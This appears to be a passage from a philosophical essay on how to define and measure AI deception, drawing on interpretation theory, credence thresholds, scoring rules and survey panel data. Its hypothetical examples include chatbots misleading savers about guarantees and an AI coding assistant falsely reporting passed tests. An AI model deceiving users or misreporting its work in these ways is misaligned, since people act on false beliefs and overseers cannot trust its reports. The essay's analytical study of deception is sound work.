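| | Confident reading | Carefree reading |
|---|---|---|
| Probability she gives to losing her savings | 0.25 | 0.55 |
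| How heavily she weighs that loss | 100 | 50 |
| Expected loss | 25 | 27.5 |
| Buys cover at 30 | No | No |
| Buys cover at 26 | No | Yes |
| Takes her savings to be safe | Yes | No |

On the confident reading, she thinks her savings are probably safe, though losing them would be a disaster. On the carefree reading, she expects to lose them and doesn't mind so much. The chatbot is supposed to have caused her to believe falsely that her savings are guaranteed. The confident reading allows this belief, but the carefree reading rules it out, because someone who thinks her savings are guaranteed must also think they are safe.

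Other readings also fit her behaviour. If *r* is the risk she sees and *L* is the weight she gives the loss, she declines whenever *r* × *L* is less than 30. Even a risk of 0.9 fits if she gives the loss a weight of no more than 33.

The insurer could try a lower premium. If Mara buys cover at 26 but not at 28, the numbers in the confident reading are wrong. But a risk of 0.25 and a loss weighed at 110 would give an expected loss of 27.5, the same as on the carefree reading. Varying the premium can reveal the product of the risk and the weight of the loss, but not either one separately.

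A different kind of choice can separate them. Davidson credits Frank Ramsey with the method, which begins with an event that the person considers as likely to happen as not. If Mara prefers tea to coffee, but doesn't care whether heads brings her tea and tails coffee or the other way round, then she gives heads a probability of one half. The evaluator can use the coin to measure how much she values other things. He can ask whether she would rather pay 45 for certain or toss the coin and lose her savings if it lands heads. If she weighs the loss at 100 or 110, she will pay, because the toss has an expected loss of at least 50. If she weighs it at 50, she will toss. Once he knows the weight, he can infer from her choices about insurance how likely she thinks the loss is.

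This assumes that losing her savings to a coin would be as bad for her as losing them to the market. If so, the tie in the table was due to a lack of evidence, and Mara's belief was not indeterminate. The method also assumes that her preferences form a rational pattern, so that her choices about the coin would be consistent with her choices about the insurance.

### If the person may be irrational

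Without that assumption, even a complete record of someone's behaviour is not enough. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a similar result about preferences in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, which concerns AI systems that try to work out what people want by watching them. Their observer knows how the person's environment works. He also knows her entire policy π, a rule that specifies what she would do in every possible situation, so he would learn nothing more from watching her.

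The observer tries to split the policy π into a reward function *R* and a planner *P*. The reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation according to how much the person wants it. The planner turns any reward function into a policy, so it contains all of her rationality and biases. A pair explains her behaviour if *P*(*R*) = π. The first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, there is a planner that satisfies this equation. The proof takes one line, because there is always a planner that produces π whatever the reward function is.

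One might hope to exclude such planners by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Anyone who has a pair that fits can easily compute π from it, so no such pair can be much simpler than π itself. But some absurd pairs consist of little more than π. Three examples are:

1. The person wants nothing, and simply behaves as she does.
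2. She wants, in each situation, to do exactly what she does, and she is perfectly rational.
3. She wants to avoid doing exactly what she does, and she always picks the worst action by her own lights.

They prove that all three are among the simplest pairs that fit. They also prove that if a sensible pair fits, a pair with the opposite reward function and a reversed planner fits too and is about as simple. For example, the explanation that Mara wants to keep her money and is fairly good at it is about as simple as the explanation that she wants to lose it and is just as bad at that. Both proofs assume a programming language in which a few basic operations, such as reversing a sign, take only short programs. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that the sensible pair is more complex than the absurd ones. It would have to specify, for instance, how much irrelevant numbers affect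 what a person will pay, and why they do so more for chocolate than for wine.

The theorems do not show directly that a person's beliefs are indeterminate, because the formal model has no separate term for beliefs and includes any false ones she acts on in the planner. Still, if nothing restricts the planner, it is hard to see what would restrict the beliefs in it. An example in an appendix comes closest to Mara's case. Alice has a very strong hand at poker, and calls when Bob bets confidently. She may want his money and judge from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and judge from his confidence that he has the one hand that beats hers. Her call fits both explanations, which give her opposite beliefs about who will win.

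Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that Alice's thought process might show what she wants. If she calculates the odds from the cards, she wants the money. But they point out that we would first have to know which parts of that process represent the cards and which represent Bob's manner, and for a human that means finding out what goes on in her brain. In practice, we would watch what Alice does when she already knows Bob's hand. They note that this too relies on assumptions about how people think, which they call normative assumptions and which no amount of observation can supply.

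Interpretivists can accept this conclusion. They already assume that people are roughly rational when they infer beliefs from behaviour, and the absurd pairs clearly violate this principle of charity. The result is more troubling for them when the explanations are all sensible. Charity rules out the explanation that Mara is trying to lose her money, but it doesn't settle whether her reserve or her "yes, guaranteed" is the lapse. People's views of what is rational also differ. In experiments by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, which Armstrong and Mindermann cite, people disagreed about the rational choice in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

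### Words and charity

An interpreter could ask Mara what she believes. Davidson thinks a theory of choice needs speech anyway, because an interpreter can hardly tell what someone is betting on without understanding her words. But he points out that speech also combines two unknowns, since whether a person holds a sentence true depends on both what she believes and what the sentence means to her. Mara holds "my savings are guaranteed" true. Her belief is false if by "guaranteed" she means that somebody has promised to cover any losses, but true if she means only that nobody has ever lost money in the fund, which is exactly what the chatbot told her.

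Further questions will often decide between these meanings. The evaluator could ask Mara who would pay if the fund collapsed, or find out whether she calls her morning bus "guaranteed" because it has never failed to come. But she may never have drawn the distinction before he asked. Dennett warns that conversation constantly makes people put precise words to convictions that were not precise. He imagines a customer who asks for some baked beans and gets the reply "How many?" Mara may give a definite answer about who would pay, but that doesn't show she had one in mind when she said "yes, guaranteed".

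Charity reduces the number of ties further, but it biases the interpreter against finding deception, because an interpreter who prefers to attribute true beliefs will, other things being equal, prefer the interpretation on which nobody has deceived Mara. This bias matters most when the agent palters. A careful listener would conclude from the chatbot's remark only that no customer has lost money so far, so the more rational we assume Mara to be, the less likely we are to attribute to her the false belief that the remark suggests. An interpreter can correct for this by remembering that people expect what they are told to be relevant, but must then judge how much an ordinary listener would infer beyond the literal words.

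The philosopher David Lewis proposed a fuller set of constraints on interpretation in *Radical Interpretation* (1974). He asked how all the physical facts about a man called Karl could determine what Karl believes, wants and means. His principle of charity requires the interpreter to credit Karl with the beliefs and desires he ought to have, given his life so far. Karl's beliefs and desires must also give him good reasons for what he does, and his beliefs should normally show in what he is disposed to say. Lewis was confident that these and a few other constraints would rarely leave two interpretations equally good. He thought that if two interpretations perfectly met every known constraint, this would show only that we had not yet found all the constraints.

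That is a hope rather than an argument, and it concerns perfect interpretations, which Mara may not have. Her words support Brown's interpretation and her reserve supports Jones's, so each interpretation slightly violates one of Lewis's constraints. To choose between them, we would need to know how much each constraint counts.

### Which beliefs remain tied

Dennett thinks radically different but equally good interpretations of a human being are possible in theory, but that we can ignore them in practice. He may well be right about those. But a verdict on deception can depend on a single belief, and Brown and Jones can agree about nearly everything else in Mara's life and still disagree about the fund.

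For many beliefs, such a tie is hard to imagine. When Sartre's prisoner names the cemetery, the guards go there and search it. Anyone who denied that they believed him would have to explain why else they went. Or suppose an AI coding assistant falsely reports that a program has passed its tests, and an engineer who badly wants to avoid a failure releases the program that afternoon. On any reasonable interpretation, she believed the report. If all the tied interpretations agree about whether someone holds a particular belief, their other differences don't make that belief indeterminate.

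Ties between interpretations are more likely when the belief involves a loosely defined word, when acting on it requires little of the person, or when her desires are as uncertain as her beliefs. "My savings are guaranteed" and "this chatbot cares about me" are both examples. Someone may say that a companion chatbot cares about her, confide in it every evening, and then delete it without hesitation when a cheaper one appears. Perhaps she believed that it cared and didn't mind hurting it, or perhaps she never believed it and enjoyed talking as if she did. Evidence about how she treats people she thinks care about her might settle the matter. But if she is inconsistent with them too, both interpretations may fit everything she would ever say or do.

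## Degrees of confidence and the measurement of error

Brown and Jones, the two interpreters who disagree about Mara, must each decide whether she believes *p*, the proposition that her savings are guaranteed. Part of their difficulty may be that the question allows only two answers. Mara gave a more precise answer when she rated her confidence in *p* at 35 out of 100 before the chatbot's remark, 70 straight after it and 55 a week later. An evaluator could use these ratings to judge the chatbot in two ways. He could choose a level of confidence that counts as belief, or he could drop the word "belief" and measure how far the remark moved her confidence away from the truth.

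### What a credence of 0.70 amounts to

If Mara's credence that her savings are guaranteed is 0.70, she should be willing to pay up to 70 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if they are. Genin's *Full & Partial Belief* traces this way of measuring credence to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who held that a person's bets are the most direct sign of her degrees of belief.

The stakes have to be small, because a ticket worth $100,000 might tempt or frighten Mara for reasons unrelated to her confidence. Genin mentions two other possible meanings of "degree of belief": how willing a person is to assent to *p* in conversation, and how much evidence it would take to make her give *p* up. These can differ. Mara readily says "yes, guaranteed", but one news report about a failed fund might change her mind. Her betting price might also vary with her situation, as Rowbottom's explanation of in-between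 believing suggests. For now, I assume that it doesn't, and that her ratings match the prices she would pay.

### Belief above a threshold

Genin describes two obvious ways to connect credence with belief, and thinks both face formidable problems. On the first, a person believes only what she is completely certain of. But someone with a credence of 1 in *p* should be willing to stake her house on it to win a penny, and people are hardly ever that sure of anything. The engineer who released a program because of an AI assistant's false report may have had a slight doubt about the report. If belief required certainty, that doubt would mean the assistant had not deceived her.

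The other way is to set a threshold below 1, so that a person believes *p* if her credence in it is at least, say, 0.6. Mara's 70 counts as belief at that threshold but not at 0.8. Nothing about Mara makes one of these the correct threshold. Marsili (2014), in *Lying as a scalar phenomenon*, raises a similar difficulty about speakers who think what they say is only partly true. If we count a speaker as lying when he thinks his statement is true to degree 0.5, it seems unreasonable not to count one who puts it at 0.51, and then 0.52, and so on. Marsili adds that nobody can feel the difference between 0.49 and 0.51.

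An arbitrary line can still be useful. Krauss (2017), in *Lying, risk and accuracy*, imagines a law that defines theft as taking property worth at least $100. Taking $40 is wrong for the same reason as taking $100, but the police may not have time to investigate such small amounts. A regulator might likewise decide to investigate a chatbot only if it has raised people's credence in a falsehood above 0.8. That would be a sensible use of the regulator's time, but it would not show that a person with a credence of 0.79 lacks the belief.

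The lottery case shows that no confidence threshold matches many people's judgments about belief. A player with one of 10,000 tickets is surer that she will lose (0.9999) than that her son is at school (perhaps 0.99), yet many people feel that she believes only the second. Any threshold low enough to count the second as a belief also counts the first. The difference may be in her grounds, because she watched her son walk through the school gate but knows only the odds for her ticket.

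If belief is confidence above a threshold, someone with a ticket in a large lottery believes it will lose, even if she is reluctant to say so. She should then believe the same of every other ticket, and together these beliefs imply that no ticket will win, which she knows is false. This problem, the lottery paradox, arises for any threshold below 1. At a threshold of 0.8, six tickets are enough, because each has a 5/6 chance of losing, or about 0.83.

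The reply also has odd implications for deception. Suppose a woman with a lottery ticket has no idea how many tickets there are until she reads the organiser's leaflet, which truthfully states that there are 10,000. Her credence that she will lose rises from about one half to 0.9999, but her ticket wins. If 0.9999 is enough for belief, the leaflet caused her to believe something false, and under the simple schema the organiser deceived her, although most of us would say that he told her the odds.

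### Whether ordinary belief is weak

The way people use the word "believe" might supply the threshold. Hawthorne, Rothschild and Spectre (2016), in *Belief is weak*, argue that in everyday English a person need only think something likely to count as believing it, though she would need to be nearly certain to assert it properly.

One of their arguments is that "It's raining but I'm not sure it's raining" sounds wrong, whereas "I believe it's raining, but I'm not sure" sounds fine. They also find it reasonable to believe that a lottery ticket with a one-in-a-hundred chance of winning will lose, even though one should not flatly assert it. Their third argument is that "I don't think she's coming" usually means that the speaker thinks she is not coming. "Want" works the same way, since "I don't want to go" usually means "I want not to go", but stronger verbs such as "need" do not. Because "want"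 is weaker than "need", they infer that "think" and "believe" are probably weak too.

In *Strong Belief is Ordinary*, Clarke (2022) replies to each argument. "I believe" at the start of a sentence often works as a hedge, so the speaker may be softening a claim about the rain rather than describing her state of mind. Intuitions about the lottery conflict. It seems acceptable to believe that the ticket will lose because a loss is almost certain, but also unacceptable because it is not certain. Clarke's main reply is that English has other ordinary expressions for attributing belief, which behave differently from "think" and "believe" under negation. So even if those two verbs are weak, people may also have an everyday concept of strong belief, closely tied to what a person is ready to assert. He acknowledges that he has defended this possibility but not proved it.

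Whether the chatbot deceived Mara depends on whether the definition of deception uses a weak or a strong concept of belief. On the weak concept, she believed *p* right after the remark and still believed it when her credence was 0.55. On the strong concept, a credence of 0.55 is far too low for belief, although her unhedged "yes, guaranteed" is how someone with a strong belief would talk.

The weak view might even imply that she believed *p* before the remark. Clarke describes weakly believing something as thinking it likelier than the salient alternatives, and *A Puzzle About Weak Belief* likewise describes a view on which a person can rationally believe something to which she gives a low credence. Suppose Mara had three possibilities in mind: that somebody guarantees all her savings (0.35), that somebody guarantees part of them (0.33), and that nobody guarantees any (0.32). On this version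 of the view, she already believed *p* because the first possibility was the likeliest, so the chatbot did not give her the belief. If she had treated the last two as a single possibility (0.65), she would not have believed *p*.

### Measuring the error instead

Another approach is to ask how confident Mara is that *p* is true (her credence in *p*) instead of whether she believes it. Fallis and Lewis (2017) point out in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling* that a signal can mislead someone without producing an outright belief. A big bet in poker may create enough doubt to make an opponent fold, even if it doesn't convince him that the player has a strong hand. Several philosophers therefore hold that one person can deceive another just by changing the other person's credences, and some measures of AI deception also use credences.

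This approach needs a scoring rule, which is a formula that measures how far a credence lies from the truth. One of the best known squares the difference between the credence and the truth, counting the truth as 1 if the proposition is true and 0 if it is false. Since *p* is false, Mara's squared error was 0.35² = 0.1225 before the remark, 0.70² = 0.49 straight after it, and 0.55² = 0.3025 a week later. The remark quadrupled her error, and a week later the error was still more than twice its original size. None of this requires deciding whether 0.70 or 0.55 is enough for belief.

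It may seem simpler to use the plain difference, which went from 0.35 to 0.70. The reason for squaring goes back to de Finetti, who imagined an experimenter charging people a penalty according to how far their announced credences turn out to be from the truth. If someone's credence in *p* is *c* and she announces the number *x*, then with squared error she expects to pay

*c*(1 − *x*)² + (1 − *c*)*x*².

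A scoring rule is strictly proper if a person always expects her own credence, and no other, to get the best score. Squared error is strictly proper because if a person with credence *c* in a claim announces *x*, her expected squared error is *c*(1 − *x*)² + (1 − *c*)*x*², which is lowest when *x* = *c*. The plain difference between *x* and the truth value (1 if the claim is true, 0 if it is false) is not strictly proper. The expected difference is *c*(1 − *x*) + (1 − *c*)*x*. If *c* is 0.70, this is 0.42 when she announces 0.70 but only 0.30 when she announces 1, so she does better to exaggerate.

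### Skyrms's test for a misleading signal

Measuring error becomes harder when there are more than two possibilities. In 2010 the philosopher Brian Skyrms proposed a test for games in which a sender observes the state of the world and sends a signal to a receiver, who then acts. Skyrms wanted his theory to cover even bacteria, so his test uses the probabilities of states rather than beliefs. A signal is misleading if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of any false state. Skyrms calls this deception if the sender does it systematically, benefits from it, and leaves the receiver worse off.

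Skyrms's test agrees with any reasonable measure of error when there are only two states, such as "guaranteed" and "not guaranteed", because one probability can rise only if the other falls. Fallis and Lewis show that it goes wrong with three. Suppose a street performer hides a ball under one of three cups, and you give each cup a probability of 1/3. You turn over the third cup and find nothing, so your probabilities become (1/2, 1/2, 0). If the ball is under the first cup, your probability that it is under the second has risen from 1/3 to 1/2. By Skyrms's test you have been misled, because the probability of a false state has risen, even though you have correctly ruled out the third cup.

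Their second objection concerns sequences of evidence. Suppose the first of three states is true, and some evidence moves your probabilities for them from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (2/5, 2/5, 1/5). Skyrms's test counts this evidence as misleading because the second state, which is false, has become more probable. But evidence that moved you back would also count as misleading, because the third state, which is also false, would become more probable.

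Fallis and Lewis keep the idea that a misleading signal moves people away from the truth, but they measure the distance differently. They call a signal misleading if and only if it makes the receiver's probabilities as a whole less accurate, according to a suitable scoring rule. One candidate is the Brier rule, which adds up the squared errors for any number of states. Under this rule, the empty cup reduces your error from 4/9 + 1/9 + 1/9, or about 0.67, to 1/4 + 1/4 + 0, or 0.5.

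Fallis and Lewis are uncomfortable with one consequence of the revision. Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* imitate the mating signals of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that respond. Skyrms took this to be an obvious case of deception. But suppose the males' responses have fully adapted to how often each kind of female sends the signal. The signal then establishes that a female is nearby, but leaves the ratio between the probabilities of the two kinds unchanged. The male's probabilities become more accurate, as yours did with the empty cup, even though he may be about to be eaten. Fallis and Lewis accept that such a signal is sneaky but not deceptive.

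The same reasoning would apply to a chatbot whose users had learned exactly how often its reassurances were worthless. They could still make a bad bet after hearing one, but the reassurance would not have deceived them. Mara, however, has no such record, and the remark made her less accurate.

### Rules that disagree

Fallis and Lewis note that some philosophers defend the Brier rule and others the logarithmic rule, but they do not commit to any one scoring rule. The logarithmic penalty depends only on *q*, the probability assigned to the true state. It is −ln *q*, which is 0 when *q* is 1 and grows without limit as *q* approaches 0.

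The choice of error measure can change the verdict. Tom, another saver, asks the chatbot who would cover losses in the fund. It truthfully says that the government would not, then praises the company's long record of looking after its customers. In fact, nobody would cover the losses.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody would cover losses (true) | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| The company would cover them | 0.35 | 0.68 |
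| The government would cover them | 0.35 | 0 |
| Logarithmic penalty | 1.204 | 1.139 |
| Brier penalty | 0.735 | 0.925 |

The chatbot has brought Tom slightly closer to the truth on the logarithmic rule, because he now gives the true state a confidence of 0.32 instead of 0.30. On the Brier rule it has taken him further away, because he puts all of his remaining confidence in a single false state. Both rules measure something that matters. Tom is a little better off if he only needs to know whether anybody would cover his losses, but he may be worse off if he now plans to rely on the company and stops looking for insurance elsewhere.

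The result also depends on how we divide up the possibilities. Suppose we ask only whether somebody would cover the losses. Tom's credence in the falsehood that somebody would has dropped from 0.70 to 0.68. With just these two states, the Brier penalty falls from 0.98 to 0.925, so the conversation is now an improvement under the Brier rule too. An evaluator who fixed both the rule and the list of states in advance would get a definite answer, but Tom's state of mind does not determine which list to use, just as it does not determine a threshold for belief.

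Fallis and Lewis expect the proposed rules to agree in most cases, and their examples support this. Suppose the second state is true and a signal moves the receiver from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (7/9, 2/9, 0). The signal correctly rules out the third state, but it also lowers the probability of the true state and raises the probability of the first, which is false, to 7/9. They argue that this is a loss on every measure under discussion. The penalty rises from about 0.67 to 1.21 on the Brier rule and from 1.10 to 1.50 on the logarithmic rule. Tom's case is different because the probability of the true state rises slightly while the probabilities of the false states become much more unequal.

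### Losses that are nobody's fault

A speaker can make people's beliefs less accurate without deceiving them. Suppose a weather forecaster honestly raises people's credence in rain from 0.3 to 0.8. If the day turns out dry, their squared error rises from 0.09 to 0.64. She has not deceived them, because she was following the evidence, which happened to favor rain.

Skyrms and his critics require that the sender benefit, to exclude signals that mislead only by accident. They disagree about what counts as a benefit. Skyrms compares the sender's payoff with what she would have received if the receiver had known the truth. In one game that Fallis and Lewis construct, a sender gets 4 by misleading the receiver and would get 0 if he knew the truth, so she benefits by Skyrms's standard. But she could have got 12 by sending a different signal that would not have misled him. Fallis and Lewis see no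 reason to call her misleading signal deception, since it looks like a blunder.

They also drop the requirement that the receiver suffer a cost, since people sometimes deceive others for their own good. Martínez, in *Deception as Cooperation*, objects more broadly that, on Skyrms's account, a single signal can count as deceptive even when it belongs to an arrangement that serves the sender's and the receiver's interests equally well. If a chatbot gave simplified answers that served its users and developers equally well, a test applied to one answer at a time might still count some of them as deceptive.

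The definition must also specify how large an increase in error counts as deception. If Mara's credence had risen from 0.35 to 0.36, her squared error would have risen from 0.1225 to 0.1296. If every increase counted, a great many harmless conversations would be deceptive. A definition that ignores small increases needs a minimum, and choosing it raises the same difficulty as choosing a threshold for belief.

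### Damage to the hearer

Krauss applies the idea of lost accuracy to lying. If a hearer trusts a speaker and becomes more confident in a falsehood, Krauss calls the resulting loss of accuracy "epistemic damage". He argues that this damage matters because people act on their credences, and people with inaccurate credences tend not to get what they want. He proposes that a speaker lies only if she expects her statement to cause such damage to a hearer who trusts her.

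A speaker can expect a statement to make her hearer less accurate even when she thinks it is slightly more likely to be true than false. Suppose her credence in a proposition is 0.51 and her hearer's is 0.5. She asserts it flatly, and he moves to 0.8. Calculated from her credence, his expected squared error rises from 0.25 to 0.51 × 0.2² + 0.49 × 0.8², or about 0.33, because she sounded much surer than she is. Chatbots can make their users less accurate in the same way by stating doubtful things in a confident tone.

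Benton (2018), in *Lying, Accuracy, and Credence*, gives examples of lies that cause no expected damage and of sincere assertions that do. In one, the hearer is already certain of a falsehood and the speaker asserts it, knowing it is false. The hearer's credence cannot rise, so there is no damage, but the speaker has plainly lied. In another, speaker and hearer both have a credence of 0.8 in a proposition. The speaker sincerely asserts it, expecting the hearer to become a little more confident. If the hearer moves to 0.9, his expected squared error, calculated from the speaker's credence, rises from 0.16 to 0.17.

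If Mara had been certain from the start that her savings were guaranteed, nothing the chatbot told her could have increased her error. A measure that compares her accuracy before and after would therefore not count even an outright lie as deceptive. Marsili, in *Immoral lies and partial beliefs*, notes that on most standard accounts the liar in such a case is still trying to deceive, because he gives the hearer a further reason to keep her false belief. The measure can also count honest speech as deceptive, as with Benton's sincere speaker, because speech that sounds more confident than the speaker is can make the hearer less accurate.

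Marsili concludes that Krauss conflates whether a statement is a lie with how bad the attempt to deceive is. On Marsili's account, a speaker lies if she asserts something that she herself thinks more likely false than true, while the damage she expects to cause measures how bad her attempt to deceive is. Marsili agrees, however, that Benton's cases show that this measure needs refining.

Deception requires that the attempt succeed. Krauss distinguishes the damage a speaker expects to do to the hearer's accuracy from the damage she does. Sartre's prisoner expected to make the guards less accurate about where his comrade was but made them more accurate, so he did them no damage, which fits the verdict that he did not deceive them. Jung, in *Gradual Lies*, objects to Krauss that bald-faced lies, which the audience sees through, do not leave anybody worse off. Krauss can answer that his condition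 concerns what would happen if the hearer trusted the speaker. Someone defining deception can agree with Jung, because a lie that nobody believes does not deceive anyone.

### When no single number fits

So far every calculation has assumed that people have exact credences. Mara wrote "35" because the form asked for a number, and she might have had no more reason to write 35 than 30 or 45. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, in *Scoring imprecise credences*, describe an urn with ten balls, where you know that three are red but know nothing about the other seven. The chance of drawing a red ball is at least 0.3, but you have no reason to favour any particular number above that. Some philosophers, including James Joyce, think that in such cases a person's confidence should be a set of numbers, called an imprecise credence. Here the set would be everything from 0.3 to 1. The set can also have gaps. If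 you find a coin outside a factory that makes only coins with a 1/4 or a 3/4 chance of landing heads, your credence in heads might contain just those two numbers.

Imprecise credences make it harder to compare a person's accuracy before and after a conversation. Suppose Mara talks to a chatbot, and her confidence in the falsehood *p* goes from a range of 0.3–0.8 to a range of 0.5–0.7. The squared error of the lowest number in her range, which is the closest to the truth, rises from 0.09 to 0.25, while that of the highest falls from 0.64 to 0.49. The chatbot made her less accurate if we score her by the midpoint, which rises from 0.55 to 0.60, but more accurate if we score her by the highest number.

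One might look for a better scoring rule to settle such cases. In 2012 Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved that no strictly proper scoring rule exists for imprecise probabilities. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler generalise the result slightly and present it as a conflict between conditions that many philosophers find attractive:

1. A person's confidence may be imprecise.
2. The inaccuracy of her state is a single number.
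3. That number depends only on her state and on whether the proposition is true.
4. Very similar states have very similar inaccuracy.
5. If she regards one state as rational, she must also regard as rational any state that is at least as accurate whatever the truth turns out to be.
6. A rational person regards only her own state as rational, as far as accuracy is concerned.

They call the last condition strict immodesty. It is the counterpart of strict propriety, under which a person expects her own credence to be more accurate than any other.

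A short argument shows why these conditions conflict. Starting from the range 0.3 to 0.5, one can gradually raise the top to 0.7, then raise the bottom to 0.4, then lower the top back to 0.5 and the bottom back to 0.3. This traces a loop through many different ranges. Each range would have some level of inaccuracy if *p* were true, and by the fourth condition this level changes without jumps along the loop. Since it must return to its starting value, two different ranges on the loop, A and B, must be equally inaccurate if *p* is true. If *p* is false, one of them, say B, is at least as accurate as the other. B is therefore at least as accurate as A whether or not *p* is true. By the fifth condition, someone whose state is A must regard B as rational too, which the sixth condition forbids. Exact credences avoid the problem because they lie on a line from 0 to 1, and any path along a line that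 returns to its start must pass through the same points twice.

The midpoint rule gives the range 0.3 to 0.8 the same score as an exact credence of 0.55, so a chatbot could turn a person's precise opinion into near-total uncertainty without changing their accuracy score. The worst-member rule gives an exact credence of 0.5 a better score than the range 0.3 to 0.8 whether *p* is true or false, so it penalises people for being imprecise even when their evidence is imprecise.

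Philosophers have responded by giving up different conditions. Joyce gives up the second, so accuracy is no longer always a single number. Neither of two states then has to be more accurate than the other, and this may be true of Mara's two ranges. If so, the question of whether the chatbot made her less accurate has no answer.

Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler instead give up strict immodesty, which they find too demanding because it requires someone whose credence in rain is 0.9 to regard a credence of 0.901 as irrational. They hold that a rational person must regard her own state as rational but may regard other states as rational too. Inaccuracy can then still be measured as a number. An evaluator could compare Mara's two ranges, but only after choosing among several permissible rules, which may give different answers.

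They also report that, in conversation, Richard Pettigrew and Hannes Leitgeb drew the opposite lesson and rejected imprecise credences. If that is a claim about how rational people should think, it doesn't supply the missing number for Mara, who may not have a precise credence, whether or not she should. An evaluator can make her write one down, but he would then be scoring a number she gave because his form required it.

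Giving forecasters a reason to report a range honestly raises a related difficulty. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) considers forecasters who cannot decide what to report because the numbers in their range favour different reports. It concludes that they cannot resolve this themselves without getting rid of their uncertainty, and that whoever will use the forecast has to tell them his preferences, such as that he cares most about the worst case. An evaluator could give Mara the same instruction, and by that rule the chatbot improved her accuracy, but if he had told her to go by the midpoint, the chatbot would have reduced her accuracy.

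When a shift in confidence is large enough, we can tell whether the person's error grew without choosing a single number from each range. For example, if a remark moves someone's confidence in a falsehood from between 0.1 and 0.3 to between 0.6 and 0.9, every number in the new range is further from the truth than every number in the old one.

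## Evidence on how settled people's beliefs are

Mara's rating fell from 70 to 55 in a week, but she is a made-up example, and real people may be steadier. Political scientists can check this by asking the same people the same question more than once. They call such a survey a panel and each round of interviews a wave. A panel cannot show directly that a belief is indeterminate, since people with definite beliefs may answer carelessly. But if nearly everyone gave the same answer every time, anyone defining AI deception could treat cases like Mara's as rare exceptions.

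### Answers that change between interviews

*The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (Converse, 1964) reported on a panel study that asked a sample of Americans the same policy questions about every two years over four years. On a typical question, about 65% of people took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the 50% expected if everyone had answered by tossing a coin.

Converse could predict people's positions in the third interview as well from the first interview as from the second. If people had been changing their minds gradually, the second interview should have been the better predictor. He concluded that on any issue there is a hard core of people whose opinion never changes, while most of the others answer at random. This model fitted the answers almost perfectly on whether government or private business should provide things like housing and electrical power.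 On that issue, he put the hard core at less than a fifth of the electorate. The model fitted answers on other issues less well, which he attributed to a small number of people who really had changed their minds.

If a proportion *s* of the public has a fixed opinion and everyone else tosses a coin, the proportion who take the same side twice is *s* + (1 − *s*)/2. This equals 65% when *s* is 0.3, which would mean that on a typical question 30% of people have an opinion and 70% do not. But we could not tell which people were in the 70%, because a quarter of the coin-tossers would take the same side three times in a row by chance.

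*Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion* re-examines the same panel and rejects the claim that only 20 to 30 per cent of Americans have true attitudes, partly because an attitude can vary over time without being absent or random. The political scientist Christopher Achen argued in 1975 that people have very stable attitudes but struggle to work out exactly what survey questions mean. Zaller and Feldman (1987), in *Frame of Reference and the Survey Response*, describe this as a dispute over whether to blame "vague minds" or "vague questions".

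Vague questions cannot fully explain why people's answers changed. Converse found that people who had brought up an issue on their own elsewhere in the interview gave much steadier answers to the standard question about it, which suggests that the question was clear enough for them.

### Answers assembled from what comes to mind

*A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) proposes that most people have conflicting "considerations", or reasons for favouring one side, on most issues, rather than a fixed opinion or no views at all. In this theory, people answer a question by averaging whichever considerations come to mind, and those they have thought about recently are more likely to come to mind.

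This would explain why earlier questions affect later answers. In a Cold War experiment, 37 per cent of Americans were willing to let communist reporters into the United States. The figure was 73 per cent among those who were first asked about letting American reporters into Russia, which most people favoured.

Zaller and Feldman studied the considerations behind people's answers in a telephone survey of 457 people in May 1987 and 360 in June. It covered job guarantees, government services and aid to black Americans. Half the respondents answered each question and then described what had gone through their minds. The other half had to talk about the ideas in the question before answering. Between 36 and 48 per cent of the first group showed some sign of being torn, depending on the issue. About three-quarters of the second group, which had to think harder, did so.

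One respondent, a teacher, emphatically favoured more government spending in May because schools were in crisis. In June the teacher favoured cuts because government had grown too big, and did not mention schools. The teacher showed no sign of conflict in either interview. This seems to have been common, because conflict within a single interview hardly predicted whether a person's answer would change. Conflict across the two interviews did predict it. In the group that answered first, people whose remarks all pointed the same way in both months kept their answer 87 to 96 per cent of the time. People whose remarks were evenly split kept it 50 to 59 per cent of the time, although there were at most eleven of them on any issue. The contrast was weaker in the other group, perhaps because the coders made more mistakes classifying its remarks.

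Asking people whether they are sure may fail to detect unsettled belief, as in the teacher's case, because a person may be sure of something in May and equally sure of the opposite in June.

Zaller and Feldman's theory can also account for Converse's thirteen in twenty without dividing the public into people with fixed opinions and people who answer at random. Suppose that 77 per cent of a person's considerations favour one side, and that she answers from the first one that comes to mind. The chance that she takes the same side twice is 0.77² + 0.23², or about 0.65. A public made up entirely of such people would change its answers about as often as one in which three in ten people have fixed opinions and the other seven answer as if by tossing a coin. If the question allowed only two answers, even a third interview would not distinguish these two publics, because just under half of each would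 give the same answer all three times.

Zaller later wrote that the book in which he developed the theory understated the force of opinions that people may be unable to articulate in a survey. A person whose survey answers change may therefore still have a more stable underlying opinion.

### Right answers and wrong answers

These questions were mostly about what governments should do, whereas deception requires a false belief. People's beliefs about facts might be steadier than their opinions about policy. Graham (2023), in *Measuring Misperceptions?*, tested whether people who give false answers in surveys firmly believe them.

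In most of Graham's surveys, people chose between two answers, gave their certainty on a scale from 50 to 100 per cent, and did the same again weeks or months later. If someone chooses the same answer again, Graham takes her new certainty as her remaining belief in it. If she switches, he subtracts her new certainty from 100 per cent. For example, one Republican was 87 per cent certain that Barack Obama had never released his birth certificate, reasoning that doing so would have settled where he was born. A year later, the same person was 75 per cent certain that Obama had released it, so the remaining belief in the original answer was 25 per cent.

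The table gives the average belief in people's original answers, both when they first gave them and when Graham asked again. Blind guessing would produce a remaining belief of 0.5.

| Subject | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Political facts, such as which party controls the House (420 people) | 0.88, then 0.83 | 0.70, then 0.55 |
| Political controversies (886 people) | 0.85, then 0.79 | 0.74, then 0.55 |
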